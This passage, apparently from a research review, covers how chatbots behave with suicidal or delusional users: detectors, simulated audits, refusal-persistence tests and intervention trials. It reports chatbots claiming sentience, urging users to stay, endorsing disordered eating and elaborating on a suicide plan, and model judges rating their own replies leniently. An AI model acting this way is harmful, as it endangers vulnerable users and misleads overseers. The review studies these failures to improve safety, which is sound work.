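A company that uses the chatbot's conduct as a trigger has to detect it cheaply in millions of replies. Akpinar and colleagues chose their eight behaviours partly because a detector can recognise each from a single reply. In four, the chatbot claims to be conscious, to have lived a human life, to have a body or to feel emotions. In the others, it asks the user to stay for the chatbot's sake, presents itself as better than human company, promises to agree with the user whatever the evidence, or helps the user spy on someone. Polite phrases such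 as "I'm happy to help" do not count, and neither do discussions of whether machines could be conscious.

None of the eight is endorsing a delusion or encouraging self-harm, so a company would need other detectors for those.

The researchers wrote prompts intended to provoke each behaviour and collected 47,062 replies from several models as training data. A language model labelled each reply three times for every behaviour, and the researchers kept the majority label. Only 2.7% of these labels were positive.

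The two-stage detector, called a cascade, first converts a reply into 3,072 numbers that represent its meaning. Eight simple statistical models use these numbers to estimate the probability of each behaviour. A language model then judges each likely case three times, and the majority again decides.

On replies labelled by a person, the cascade had a precision (positive predictive value) of 0.86 and a recall (sensitivity) of 0.76, averaged over the eight behaviours. Its F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.79. The language model alone had a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.78, so the cascade raised fewer false alarms but missed slightly more cases. The cascade also needed 73% fewer calls to the language model. Only one person labelled the replies. The researchers chose the replies to include plenty of positive cases, so precision would probably be lower in ordinary traffic.

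The cascade's precision on real conversations varied. In a small set of annotated messages from the chat-log study, 97% of its detections were correct. In Replika conversations that users had posted on Reddit, the figure was about 76%, with wide uncertainty. Role-play is a likely source of errors in the Replika conversations. The language model on its own flagged 27% of the Replika replies for claiming a body, often because of stage directions describing a gesture or a touch. A companion chatbot may produce a lot of such text for a user who knows it is fiction.

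### One detection or several

Akpinar and colleagues also ran the cascade on 6,237 chatbot turns from 705 conversations in the DelusionEval data. It flagged at least one behaviour in 14.9% of the turns. In WildChat, a large collection of more ordinary conversations with older OpenAI models, it flagged 1.5% of about 10,000 turns.

The detections clustered. Next-turn persistence is the chance that the cascade detects a behaviour in the turn right after one where it detected the same behaviour. Dividing this by the behaviour's overall rate gives the lift:

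lift = P(detected next turn | detected this turn) ÷ P(detected in any turn)

A lift of 1 would mean that a behaviour is no more likely than usual in the turn after it is detected. The lifts ranged from about 3.6 for claiming emotions to 7.3 for asking the user to stay. If a behaviour appeared in 3% of turns, detecting it in one turn would raise the chance of detecting it in the next to between 11% and 22%. Co-occurrence lifts, which compare different behaviours within the same turn, ranged from about 3.6 to 15.3. A behaviour with a 3% rate would therefore appear in between 11% and 46% of the turns that contained the other behaviour.

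These lifts don't establish that one bad reply leads to another. Suppose that a tenth of conversations have the behaviour in 20% of turns and the rest never have it. The overall rate is 2%, and the chance after a detection is 20%, so the lift is 10 even though no turn affects the next. The DelusionEval excerpts probably have some of this pattern, because researchers selected them for particular behaviours. Behaviours also co-occur partly because their definitions overlap. For example, a chatbot that begs the user to stay because it would be lonely has both claimed an emotion and asked the user to stay for its own sake.

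A second detection adds information, which matters more to a company choosing a rule than why detections cluster. But a rule that requires the same behaviour in two consecutive turns would exclude 78% to 89% of detections at a 3% rate. Counting any two flagged turns out of ten is less strict.

The percentages in the table below are calculated from the two flag rates, 14.9% and 1.5%, assuming that turns are independent. If detections cluster in certain chats, the share of chats with any detection would be lower, and the 0.9% figure would probably be higher.

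| Rule | What it catches | What it misses | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flagged turn in ten | 80% of DelusionEval excerpts and 14% of ordinary chats | Behaviour the detector doesn't recognise | None |
| Two flagged turns in ten | 45% of DelusionEval excerpts and 0.9% of ordinary chats | A single serious reply, or a chat that ends early | One to nine more turns |
| Two behaviours in one turn | Replies that combine, for example, a claim of love with a claim to be better than friends | One behaviour that recurs alone for weeks | None |

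The 14% may include correct detections of harmless replies. In one WildChat reply that the cascade flagged, the chatbot recalled its old account on Roblox, a gaming platform. The claim was false but seems unlikely to hurt anyone. Acting on one detection is still sensible if the system only rewrites the reply, because the user loses almost nothing. For a response that the user would notice, such as a break prompt or a reviewer reading the chat, waiting for a second detection avoids most of the needless interventions but misses nearly half of the excerpts that the one-detection rule catches.

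Nobody has yet tested whether either rule identifies people who are later harmed. To find out, researchers would need to follow users with many detections and users with few, and record how both groups fare.

### The user's words and the chatbot's conduct

A trigger based on the user's words requires a judgement about the user. A system that flags delusions has to distinguish a delusional user writing about a prophet from one who is drafting a novel or belongs to a religion. The correct judgement can also change over time, as it did for one participant in the chat-log study who started by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of a character.

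When the chatbot claims to be conscious or tells the user that friends are unnecessary, the company can correct it without deciding whether the user is ill, lonely or joking, because the correction is appropriate in all three cases. Correcting the chatbot can have a drawback, since some people use companion chatbots precisely for the affection, but it involves no diagnosis and no report to anyone else.

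Chatbot behaviour can be as hard to recognise as user behaviour. In the validation sample for the chat logs, all three human raters agreed on 17 of 20 messages when judging whether a chatbot had claimed sentience, but on 10 of 20 when judging whether it had expressed friendship. For users' messages, they agreed on 18 of 20 for suicidal thoughts and 13 of 20 for delusions. Suicidal statements and claims of sentience therefore seem better candidates for automatic triggers than expressions of friendship or delusions.

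To detect suicidal disclosures, a company has to check the user's messages, because a user may be in danger even when nothing is wrong with the chatbot's replies. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,000 real sessions with Ash, a mental health chatbot. Most of the paper's authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. A separate classifier scans users' messages and triggers a crisis banner. Clinicians found 80 sessions in which the classifier had missed suicidal thoughts or self-injury, but in 77 of them the chatbot itself had provided crisis resources. One user had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and its urgency. The classifier missed later messages in this code, but the chatbot interpreted them correctly and gave crisis resources.

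The study also tested a stricter threshold. A language model read each session four times, voting each time on whether to flag it, and clinicians reviewed the flagged sessions that the classifier had missed. In the first batch of 10,000 sessions, one vote was enough to flag a session. Only 45 of the 276 sessions reviewed (16%) were real cases, and there were more false alarms than the clinicians could keep up with. For the second batch, the researchers required three votes, and 35 of the 68 sessions reviewed (51%) were real cases.

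The stricter rule seems to have had little downside. In the first batch, none of the 318 sessions with only one or two votes was a real case in which the user had received no crisis resources. Four votes on the same text differ from four warning signs over an evening because they reduce the language model's random errors without making anyone wait. A company can therefore use them even for a suicidal disclosure.

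## How chatbots behave in simulated crises

Researchers use simulated users because it would be unethical to test bad replies on people in danger, and recorded conversations cannot show what would have happened if the chatbot had replied differently. The simulated user talks to a chatbot, and a scorer, usually another language model, rates the chatbot's replies.

Some simulated users follow a script, so every chatbot receives the same messages. This makes the results easy to compare, but the user can't react to the chatbot's replies. Other simulated users are played by a language model that responds to each reply. These conversations are more natural, but each chatbot faces a slightly different user. The results also depend on the instructions given to the model playing the user. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* told this model to stay in character and also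 try to provoke a safety failure. Such a test can show how chatbots fail, but it is a poor measure of how often they fail with ordinary users.

### Checking the scorers

A language model can score thousands of replies, but the scores are useful only if they match clinical judgement, and clinicians often disagree. In the same audit, 27 doctors rated exchanges from 1 (safe) to 10 (clearly harmful). The correlation was 0.49 between a doctor's ratings and the model's, and 0.41 between two doctors' ratings. The model therefore agreed with a doctor about as well as a second doctor did, but that level of agreement is not very good for judging a single reply. *DistressBench* (2026), a set of 718 simulated suicide and self-harm tasks, likewise reports that clinical safety labels for individual turns were unreliable. Averages over hundreds of conversations are more reliable because random errors tend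 to cancel out.

Some judging errors lean in one direction, so they do not cancel out. When four of the audited models also served as judges, they gave their own replies lower concern scores than the other judges did. In *EMPATH* (2026), a test of emotional-support chatbots in Spanish and English, the judge's scores were too generous on 10 of 19 measures when checked against a stricter rubric.

A high accuracy figure can also be misleading. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) compared a model's safety labels with human labels for 250 exchanges and found that 86.8% matched. But the model labelled only 15.2% of all the replies in the study as harmful. If the 250 exchanges had a similar mix, labelling every reply harmless would have matched the human labels about 85% of the time.

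### Ten turns with a vulnerable user

The audit with the 27 doctors, first released in February 2026, is the most detailed study of how risk changes during a conversation. Its researchers created 30 characters by combining five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want, such as confirmation of a belief or permission for a risky plan. Each character had three conversations with each of nine chatbots, 810 in total. A conversation lasted up to ten turns, each consisting of a user's message and the reply to it.

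The chatbots' behaviour became more concerning as conversations went on, most steeply when the character had mania or psychosis. The judge rated each exchange without seeing the earlier ones, so their influence on its ratings does not explain the rise. The rise may come partly from the simulated user, who was trying to provoke a failure and could push harder as the conversation continued. But the chatbots' replies were less concerning when healthy characters wanted the same six things, so the vulnerability itself seems to matter.

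A clustering algorithm produced the four patterns mentioned earlier (low risk, gradual escalation, early escalation and recovery) by grouping conversations according to how their scores changed over time. In early escalation, the trouble began just after the first turn. Four groups fitted the data better than any other number from three to ten, but they scored only 0.32 on a scale where 1 means perfectly separate groups. Many conversations must fall between two of the types, so a detector probably won't sort live chats neatly into them.

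The types still matter for deciding when to intervene. A check on the first reply would miss both kinds of escalation. Locking the chat at the first bad reply would stop an early escalation but also cut off conversations that were about to recover. Correcting the reply and continuing to monitor the chat would let those conversations continue.

The nine chatbots included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, which newer models have since replaced. Newer versions generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok.

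### From suicidal thoughts to a plan

Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, tested the public apps themselves. Most of the researchers work for Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government body. They wrote six characters, aged 13 to 68, each in two versions, one with suicidal thoughts but no plan and one with a plan. A language model played the characters in 960 conversations of 20 turns each.

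The apps included Replika and three characters on Character.AI, where users can create their own characters. Liao and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as a judge to flag nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as agreeing that the user's situation is hopeless or discouraging them from seeing a professional. They counted a conversation as high-intensity harm if it contained at least five flags.

| Chatbot | Conversations with high-intensity harm |
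|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The companion chatbots did badly, and so did Grok, a general-purpose chatbot. Even the two safest chatbots had at least one flag in nearly half their conversations.

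The chatbots diverged further when the character had a suicide plan. GPT-5.5's rate of high-intensity harm fell from 23.3% to 10.0%, while Grok's rose from 65% to 100%. Replika's average number of flags per conversation rose from 6 to 18. A company that tests its chatbot only on vague suicidal thoughts could therefore miss the chatbot's worst behaviour.

Recognising the danger did not guarantee a safe reply. Grok met the study's standard for recognising the risk in 85% of its conversations, and almost the same share contained high-intensity harm. Companion chatbots often listened without judgement but rarely referred the character to crisis support. When the character had suicidal thoughts but no plan, only 5.4% of their conversations included a crisis referral, compared with 82.9% for the general chatbots. When the character had a plan, the shares were 17.9% and 96.7%.

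A content filter may achieve little by itself. In one conversation, a simulated user was describing a suicide plan to the "Best Friend" chatbot on Character.AI when the platform's filter interrupted at turn 18. At turn 19 the chatbot went back to elaborating on the plan, and it never offered a crisis resource.

The scores rely on a judge whose labels Liao and colleagues did not compare with human ones, although six experts reviewed the definitions of the harmful behaviours. Only four of the six accepted the definition of "substituting professional care", the behaviour that increased most in the companion apps when the character had a plan. The judge may also react more strongly to explicit content. These problems could easily change the order of adjacent entries in the table, but they are unlikely to account for the gap between 10% and 85%.

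Juneja and Lomidze tested Replika using nine characters with conditions such as depression, post-traumatic stress and eating disorders. Each character got to know Replika before raising a risky subject. Of the 1,674 replies, 90.9% were supportive or echoed the user. No replies were harmful when a character with depression expressed active suicidal thoughts. But 62.5% were harmful when a character with an eating disorder talked about compensating for having eaten, usually because Replika endorsed the behaviour.

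That zero may differ from the 76.7% in the table because the studies measured different things. Juneja and Lomidze judged single replies, with only about 30 in that scenario, while Liao and colleagues added up flags over 20 turns and included characters with plans. Replika may also have changed between the two tests. Still, the results suggest that an app can respond well to the word "suicide" and yet encourage someone to stop eating.

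### After the user refuses help

In the invented example, Nora refused to call a helpline because she had called one before. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (October 2026) tests how chatbots respond to refusals like hers. The researchers ran 2,550 scripted conversations, 150 with each of 17 chatbots from eight companies.

Every conversation began with one of 15 messages, ranging from a wish never to wake up to a stated intention to die that day. Whenever the chatbot referred the user to a person or service outside the chat, the user refused, with lines such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you." This continued until the chatbot replied without a referral or the user had refused ten times. The user then sent ten lines about medieval history, so the researchers could see whether the chatbot would bring up help again.

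Every conversation contained a referral to outside help, and in 99.7% of them it came in the first reply. The chatbots differed widely in how they responded when the referral was refused. The researchers define persistence as the number of refusals after which a chatbot still recommended outside help. Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most persistent, with an average of 9.94, and Claude Opus 5.5 the least, with 0.01. Eight chatbots stopped recommending help after a single refusal at least half the time. In 27.4% of all conversations, the chatbot still recommended help after the tenth refusal.

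Chatbots persisted through only 1.26 more refusals when users stated an intention to die than when users expressed a passive wish to be dead. Persistence depended much more on which chatbot was used than on the danger the user described.

The table shows seven of the chatbots, from most to least persistent. The first three columns are percentages of the replies after a refusal, and the last is the percentage of conversations in which the chatbot recommended help again after the change of subject.

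| Chatbot | Urged outside help | Asked about safety | Asked about barriers to help | Recommended help again later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.9 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 99.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.5 | 97.0 | 1.6 | 89.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 78.1 | 99.2 | 0.0 | 54.7 |
| ChatGPT default model | 43.1 | 98.4 | 0.8 | 34.0 |
| GLM 5.3 | 28.5 | 79.9 | 12.2 | 8.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 19.2 | 83.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
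| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.6 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 76.0 |

High persistence can make a chatbot's responses seem better than they are. Gemini 3.7 Flash recommended help in almost every reply but rarely asked whether the user was safe. *EMPATH* describes the same problem in a chatbot that passes a standard safety test and then repeats one emergency number to a user who is asking for any other option.

Low persistence can also look worse than it is, because a single reply without a referral ends the count, even if the chatbot uses that reply to ask about immediate danger. Claude Opus 5.5 asked about safety in every reply after a refusal and returned to the referral in 76% of conversations. DeepSeek V4 Pro also dropped the referral early, but it almost never returned to it.

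The researchers say it is unclear how persistent a chatbot should be. They find it hard to justify dropping the subject after one refusal, but nobody has tested which way of continuing makes people more likely to seek help. They suggest drawing on gatekeeper training, which teaches ordinary people to ask someone about suicide, persuade them to accept help and connect them with it. Persuading them includes finding out what stands in the way. Only 173 (2.0%) of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help asked what was stopping the person from getting it.

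This seems the easiest failure to fix. If the chatbot had asked Nora what went wrong the last time she rang, it might have learned that she dislikes phone calls or fears an involuntary hospital stay. A text line might solve the first problem but perhaps not the second. Asking about barriers is also only a small burden on the user if the detector was wrong.

Less persistent chatbots more often presented themselves as the user's source of support, which could deepen the dependence that some interventions aim to prevent. This is one of the less certain results, because other model judges found the behaviour less often in the same replies. The researchers took more care over scoring than Liao and colleagues did. One of them coded 100 replies without seeing the model's codes, and the team analysed only the measures on which the researcher and the model agreed well.

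In all five pairs of consecutive versions, the newer model was less persistent. Persistence fell by about half in the two OpenAI pairs and only slightly in the Gemini pair. In both Claude pairs, it was already close to zero in the older versions. Nobody knows the right amount of persistence, so this does not prove that the newer models are less safe, but a company can't assume that an upgrade has kept the old behaviour.

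The script limits what the audit can show. The scripted user never explained a refusal in detail and ignored nearly every question about safety. Real people also often refuse, or take the number and never call, but some would answer questions about their safety. The audit therefore could not measure what a chatbot might have learned by asking good questions.

### Changing the reply during the conversation

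Two experiments tested whether a system can improve a conversation that is already going wrong. In the first, part of the ten-turn audit, the researchers identified the first reply in each conversation that scored at least 7 out of 10 for concern. They then continued the conversation twice, once from the original reply and once from a safer version written by another model. Over the next five turns, the chatbot's concern scores averaged about 0.4 points lower after the safer version, and the difference did not clearly fade. This improvement is small on a ten-point scale, so a company that rewrites one reply should keep checking the later ones.

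The second experiment gave the chatbot a running measure of the user's language. In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) built simulated users from the Reddit histories of 1,166 people who posted often in forums about experiences such as paranoia, hearing voices or feeling unreal. For each person, a language model read five of their old posts and imitated their style. The simulated users then talked to GPT-5, a small Llama model and a small Qwen model for 34 alternating messages.

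Shimgekar and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts in those forums from posts in forums about subjects such as cooking and physics. The classifier gives each message a DelusionScore between 0 and 1. In the intervention, the system added the score for the user's latest message to the chatbot's prompt, with an instruction to respond accordingly. A company could add this to an existing chatbot without retraining it.

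In conversations with GPT-5, the DelusionScore, which measures delusion-related language, rose by an average of 0.021 per turn without the score-based intervention and fell by 0.019 per turn with it. If a turn here means one user message, either change would come to about 0.3 over a whole conversation. The other two models showed similar reversals. For Qwen, the average score over the conversation was 0.54 with the intervention and 0.72 without it.

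The chatbot with the score gave more sensible replies. When one simulated user claimed that a forum's moderators were targeting them, the ordinary chatbot called this alarming and asked about other signs that the moderators were watching. The chatbot with the score said it could not know the moderators' intentions and offered to explain how moderation works.

But the experiment does not show that the measurement itself made the difference. The added instruction contains the words "delusion score", which may be enough to make a model cautious regardless of the number. To test this, the researchers would need to compare the measured score with a fixed warning or a random score. If a fixed warning worked equally well, a company could avoid estimating users' mental states, but the warning might make the chatbot needlessly guarded with users who are not at risk.

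The outcome also measures language rather than belief. Because the classifier learned from forums on different subjects, a chatbot could lower the score by changing the topic. The simulated user is a language model and may accept a gentle correction more readily than a person with a fixed delusion would. No real users took part, so the result is a good reason to test the method with people but not evidence that it reduces delusions.

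### What a first-reply test misses

All 17 chatbots in the refusal audit would pass a test that checks only whether they refer a suicidal user to help. Passing would reveal almost nothing about what they do after the user refuses once, and the longer simulations give little reason to think it predicts their behavior at turn 20. Even multi-turn tests are often short. In *DistressBench*, 416 of the 419 multi-turn tasks have exactly three user messages. A company should also test its chatbot with users who refuse help, change the subject or become more explicit late in the conversation, and repeat those tests for every new version. It can then judge its internal scores by how many of these situations they cover.

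Most simulated tests have a serious limitation because they bypass the consumer app. The ten-turn audit and the refusal audit reached the models through an API, a connection for developers. The app may add its own instructions, a memory of earlier chats, a helpline banner or a switch to another model, and an API test captures none of these.

The same model can behave very differently through the API and in the chat interface. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested ChatGPT models both ways. GPT-4o referred users to help 40 times as often in the chat interface, and it showed nearly twice as much negative behaviour through the API. GPT-5 showed a smaller difference in the opposite direction, with more negative behaviour in the chat interface. An API result therefore can't serve as a worst case, since the app may behave better or worse.

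Instructions alone can considerably reduce chatbots' failures. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) tested chatbots in conversations with simulated teenagers, with and without a prompt telling the chatbots how to respond to teenagers. The prompt cut the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%, but chatbots given the prompt still failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time.

Tests in the real app, like the one by Liao and colleagues, avoid this problem but make it harder to tell whether a failure came from the model, its instructions or a faulty filter. Running the same conversations inside and outside the app would help to separate these causes. The model's own replies matter even in an app with good safety layers, because those layers sometimes fail. For example, the classifier in the mental health chatbot Ash missed some cases, and the chatbot's own replies had to make up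 for it.

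## Experiments on referrals, reminders and pauses

Only experiments with people can show whether an intervention leads them to do something such as phone a helpline or go to bed, because simulated users cannot do these things. The most informative experiments are randomised trials, which assign people to different responses by chance, so that any difference in how the groups then behave is probably due to the response. Few such trials cover the responses that chatbot companies use. The most useful one compares two ways of referring someone to a crisis service.

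### Asking why someone won't call

*Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) reports a trial on Koko, an app where people post about stressful situations and other users help them see those situations differently. Morris co-founded Koko. Over six weeks in 2017, the software randomly assigned all 39,450 new users to one of two versions of the app.

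The versions differed only for users whose posts suggested a crisis, defined as a possible risk of serious, imminent physical harm from themselves or someone else. A classifier screened each post. If its confidence was 95% or lower, three trained moderators also reviewed the post, which took 77 seconds on average. This process flagged 1,580 users.

The app asked flagged users what was troubling them and showed all of them a list of crisis services. For the control group, the intervention ended there. The app asked the treatment group how likely they were to try the services, and 21.8% answered "very likely". The others saw a menu of five common reasons for not using a crisis service and could tap on any of them to read a short reply. They most often chose just wanting to chat (53.1%), not wanting the police called (42.5%) and having thoughts that were too intense (30.7%). Users who tapped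 on the concern about the police read that helplines send emergency services in fewer than 1% of cases.

Five hours later, the app asked everyone whether they had tried any of the services.

| | Plain referral | Referral plus questions about barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged users | 805 | 775 |
| Answered the follow-up | 327 | 325 |
| Said they had used a service | 130 | 159 |
| Share of those who answered | 39.8% | 48.9% |
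| Share of all flagged users | 16.1% | 20.5% |

Among people who answered the follow-up, the longer exchange led to about one more person using a service for every 11 who received it. The last row of the table assumes that nobody who ignored the follow-up used a service, which changes the figure to one more person for every 23.

The benefit probably went to the reluctant users, since the willing ones skipped the menu. In the treatment group, 69.0% of those who had answered "very likely" later said they had used a service, compared with 43.3% of the rest. If the control group had the same mix of people, and its willing members used services just as often, the exchange would have raised use among reluctant people from about 32% to 43%. This is an estimate because the app did not ask the control group how likely they were to use the services.

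Nearly six in ten flagged users did not answer the follow-up, and those at high risk were slightly less likely to answer. The difference between the groups would disappear if non-responders in the control group had used services at a rate seven or eight percentage points higher than non-responders in the treatment group. Jaroszewski and colleagues got almost the same result when they estimated the missing answers from what they knew about each user, but this can't correct for differences they did not record.

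The answers may also be biased. People in the treatment group had told the app's bot that they probably wouldn't use the services, and had read its reasons to use them. When the same bot asked whether they had tried any, some may have said yes to please it or to avoid another discussion.

The trial therefore measured self-reported contact with help, usually within half a day, but not whether suicidal thoughts eased or whether anyone made an attempt. Both groups received a referral, so the trial suggests that one kind of referral works better than another, but it does not show that a plain referral works better than nothing.

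### When the user denies being in crisis

The Koko trial also provides some evidence about false positives. Of the 1,580 flagged users the app contacted, 281 said it had misclassified them and 264 said they had posted about someone else. Yet among those who answered the follow-up, 40.7% of the first group and 47.8% of the second said they had used a crisis service.

Jaroszewski and colleagues suspect some of the denials were untrue, perhaps because the users feared the police or preferred to manage on their own. The follow-up answers may instead have been unreliable, which would also weaken the main result. Either way, a company should keep the helpline visible after someone says they are fine, but the denial is a reason not to do anything more intrusive without further evidence.

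The classifier's published accuracy also comes from a test set that contains too many crises. Its positive predictive value was 90%, with a sensitivity of 64% and a specificity of 98%, which implies that about a fifth of the test posts were crises. On the live app, only 5.4% of the people who posted were flagged. With the same sensitivity and specificity, roughly 65% of those flags would have been correct. This estimate treats each user as a single post and ignores the moderators' corrections, but it is close to the 65.5% of flagged users who acknowledged a crisis.

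### The same idea at a Dutch helpline

Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, tested a similar exchange on the website of 113, the Dutch suicide prevention helpline. About 3,800 people complete the site's anonymous self-test for suicidal thoughts each month. About 70% score in the severe range, but fewer than 10% continue to the page about contacting the helpline.

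The trial randomly assigned 1,222 people who had severe suicidal thoughts and little inclination to contact the helpline. Everyone picked a reason for their reluctance from a list. The control group then read the site's general advice. The treatment group read a message about the reason they had picked, with quotes from counsellors and from someone who had sought help. At the end, both groups chose between two buttons, "exit" and "helpline".

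Of the 772 people who finished, 33.1% of the treatment group and 35.7% of the control group clicked through to the helpline. The difference could be chance, as the confidence interval runs from 36% lower odds of clicking for the treatment group to 18% higher. The tailored message did make people say they were more likely to contact the helpline later, averaging 2.78 on a five-point scale compared with 2.55 in the control group. Because the helpline is anonymous, the researchers could not check whether they did.

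A difference between the control groups may explain why the Dutch trial did not replicate the Koko result. The Dutch trial asked both groups why they were reluctant, whereas Koko asked only the treatment group. If being asked helps and the text that follows adds little, only Koko would find a difference. Consistent with this explanation, Koko users who read about more barriers were no more likely to use a service. The trials also measured different outcomes. The Dutch trial measured clicks, which had to happen immediately, while Koko users had several hours to change their minds.

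In both Dutch groups, a third of people clicked through to the helpline, compared with the usual share of under 10%, even though the trial had excluded those most eager to call. The question about barriers may have helped, or the final screen, which made people choose between leaving and getting help. The people who agreed to take part may also have been more open to help than the average visitor. A chatbot company could cheaply separate these explanations by randomly assigning users to an ordinary helpline banner, the same banner with two buttons, or a question about what is stopping them.

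The reason people picked most often in the Dutch trial was that their problems were not serious enough. Koko's designers left a similar reason off their menu, although about 13% of the users they surveyed beforehand had said they weren't in danger and could handle things themselves. The designers could not tell whether those users were mistaken, and worried that contradicting them would seem dismissive. Unlike a fixed menu, a chatbot can ask what the person would count as serious, but so far chatbots rarely ask about barriers at all.

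### Trials that compare a list with something more

Social media platforms adopted automatic referrals before chatbot companies did, and without much evidence that young people used them. Cohen, Dobias and colleagues, including Koko's co-founder Morris, made this point in *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources* (2023). They ran a randomised test of a single-session intervention (a programme designed to help in one sitting) embedded in social media. They looked at hope as well as help-seeking, which is sensible because a person may feel better after an exchange without calling anyone.

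A French trial will compare two responses to young people with suicidal thoughts: contact from a professional and a list of resources. *Social Media–Based Professional Intervention vs Resource Provision for Youth With Suicidal Ideation* (Morgiève, Manon and colleagues, 2026), published in April, describes the plan. If those who hear from a professional do no better than those who get a list, it will be harder to justify human review at chatbot companies, which lets a stranger read users' messages.

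Researchers can measure how chatbot users feel days later, though neither the Koko trial nor the Dutch one measured distress after a week. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), people who had a single session with a chatbot that challenged their beliefs about a breakup were less distressed after seven days than people who had only filled in questionnaires. A smaller advantage seemed to persist after a month. The trial did not study people in crisis or test a referral.

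### The argument over reminders

Reminders that a chatbot is not human are meant to counter people's tendency to slip into treating it as one. The New York legislator Alex Bores, quoted in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, argues that even someone who knows they are talking to an AI starts to react as if it had emotions, and that a reminder interrupts this process. The American Psychological Association also encourages developers to build in regular reminders, according to The State News (2026). Neither argument depends on users being confused about what the chatbot is, since the reminder is meant to interrupt their absorption in the conversation.

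Public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in a February 2026 opinion paper that reminders may do nothing or even cause harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their reasoning. Several studies have found that people in relationships with chatbots already know their companion is artificial and become attached anyway, so a reminder gives them no new information.

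They then offer two ways a reminder could backfire. First, some people confide in a chatbot because it is not human and won't judge them or gossip. Reminding them of this could encourage them to confide more, and since confiding tends to strengthen attachment, it could deepen the dependence the reminder was meant to prevent. Second, a reminder could cause distress. Users can take comfort from a chatbot and also be sad that it isn't a person, and a reminder draws attention to that sadness. For someone with nobody else, this could worsen the loneliness. In the most extreme case, they fear that a user might think of suicide as a way to join the chatbot in its own reality, a wish that one young person who died expressed in their final message.

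Laestadius and Campos-Castillo do not oppose every reminder. In *Ask the expert*, an interview with Higley (2026), Campos-Castillo called for research on how reminders should be worded and timed. Both researchers expect a reminder to do less harm in a casual conversation than in one about loneliness.

### What happens when people learn it is an AI

Experiments have tested AI labels, though mostly on people meeting a chatbot for the first time. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with a total of 492 university students. Each student spent about 15 minutes exchanging written answers to questions designed to make strangers feel close. Either real people or a language model playing fictional students had written the partner's answers in advance.

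When the students thought they were talking to a person and the questions were deeply personal, they felt closer to the AI than to the real people, apparently because the AI revealed more about itself. Students who were told that their partner was an AI felt less close to it and gave shorter answers, but their closeness to it still grew. The study measured self-reported closeness to a stranger after one conversation.

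Labels also change how people judge identical words. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, every participant received AI-written replies, randomly labelled as coming from a person or an AI. Participants rated the replies labelled as human as more empathetic. In *CompanionSim* (2026), people rated companion chats with varied chatbot behaviour. In the US sample, disclaimers about being an AI made the chatbot seem less likeable and reduced people's trust in its competence. The reported effects of disclaimers did not include affective (emotional) trust, which is probably closer to attachment.

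These results give some support to the idea that disclosure weakens a bond as it forms. They also count against one of the two ways in which Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think reminders could backfire, which is that people might confide more in something they know to be artificial. The students who were told that their partner was an AI wrote less. In an experiment with 22 adults, described in PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, people also revealed more to a chatbot when the researchers introduced it as human.

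But none of these experiments tests a reminder given to someone who is already attached to a chatbot. They compare people who believe they are talking to a human with people who believe they are talking to an AI. A Replika user already knows that the chatbot is an AI, so a reminder is a much smaller change. Kleinert and colleagues also excluded anyone with mental health problems, so we can learn little from their results about the isolated users Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry about.

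Their concern about distress therefore remains untested. According to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, people benefited from 25 minutes of emotional disclosure whether they believed their partner was a human or an AI. This is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that knowing a chatbot is artificial does not cancel the relief of talking to it. But being interrupted with a reminder of that fact while crying could still be painful.

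The standard notice that a chatbot isn't human may also fail to address the belief that causes the trouble. Someone who thinks their chatbot has become conscious already agrees that it isn't human, and may find this the most exciting thing about it. In the logs from people who reported harm, chatbots often claimed to be sentient. If a chatbot does this after the app displays a disclaimer, the two statements conflict, and the user has a strong reason to prefer the chatbot's. Correcting the chatbot's own replies seems more promising than adding a notice.

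Reminders are probably safest at the start of a session, though nobody has yet randomly assigned regular companion users to different reminders and measured their attachment and distress over several weeks. A company that runs reminders on a timer can at least hold them back when its suicide detector has just been triggered. In the invented example, a reminder at 10:41 that no human is listening would be a terrible reply to Nora.

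### Break prompts and cooldowns

No published trial seems to have randomly assigned chatbot users to a break prompt or a cooldown and tracked the outcomes. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) lists earlier designs for interrupting users, including a dialog that appears after 20 minutes with a choice to exit or continue, and a screen that gradually becomes obscured after prolonged unintended use. The gradual design gives people time to finish what they are doing, which could matter in a personal conversation.

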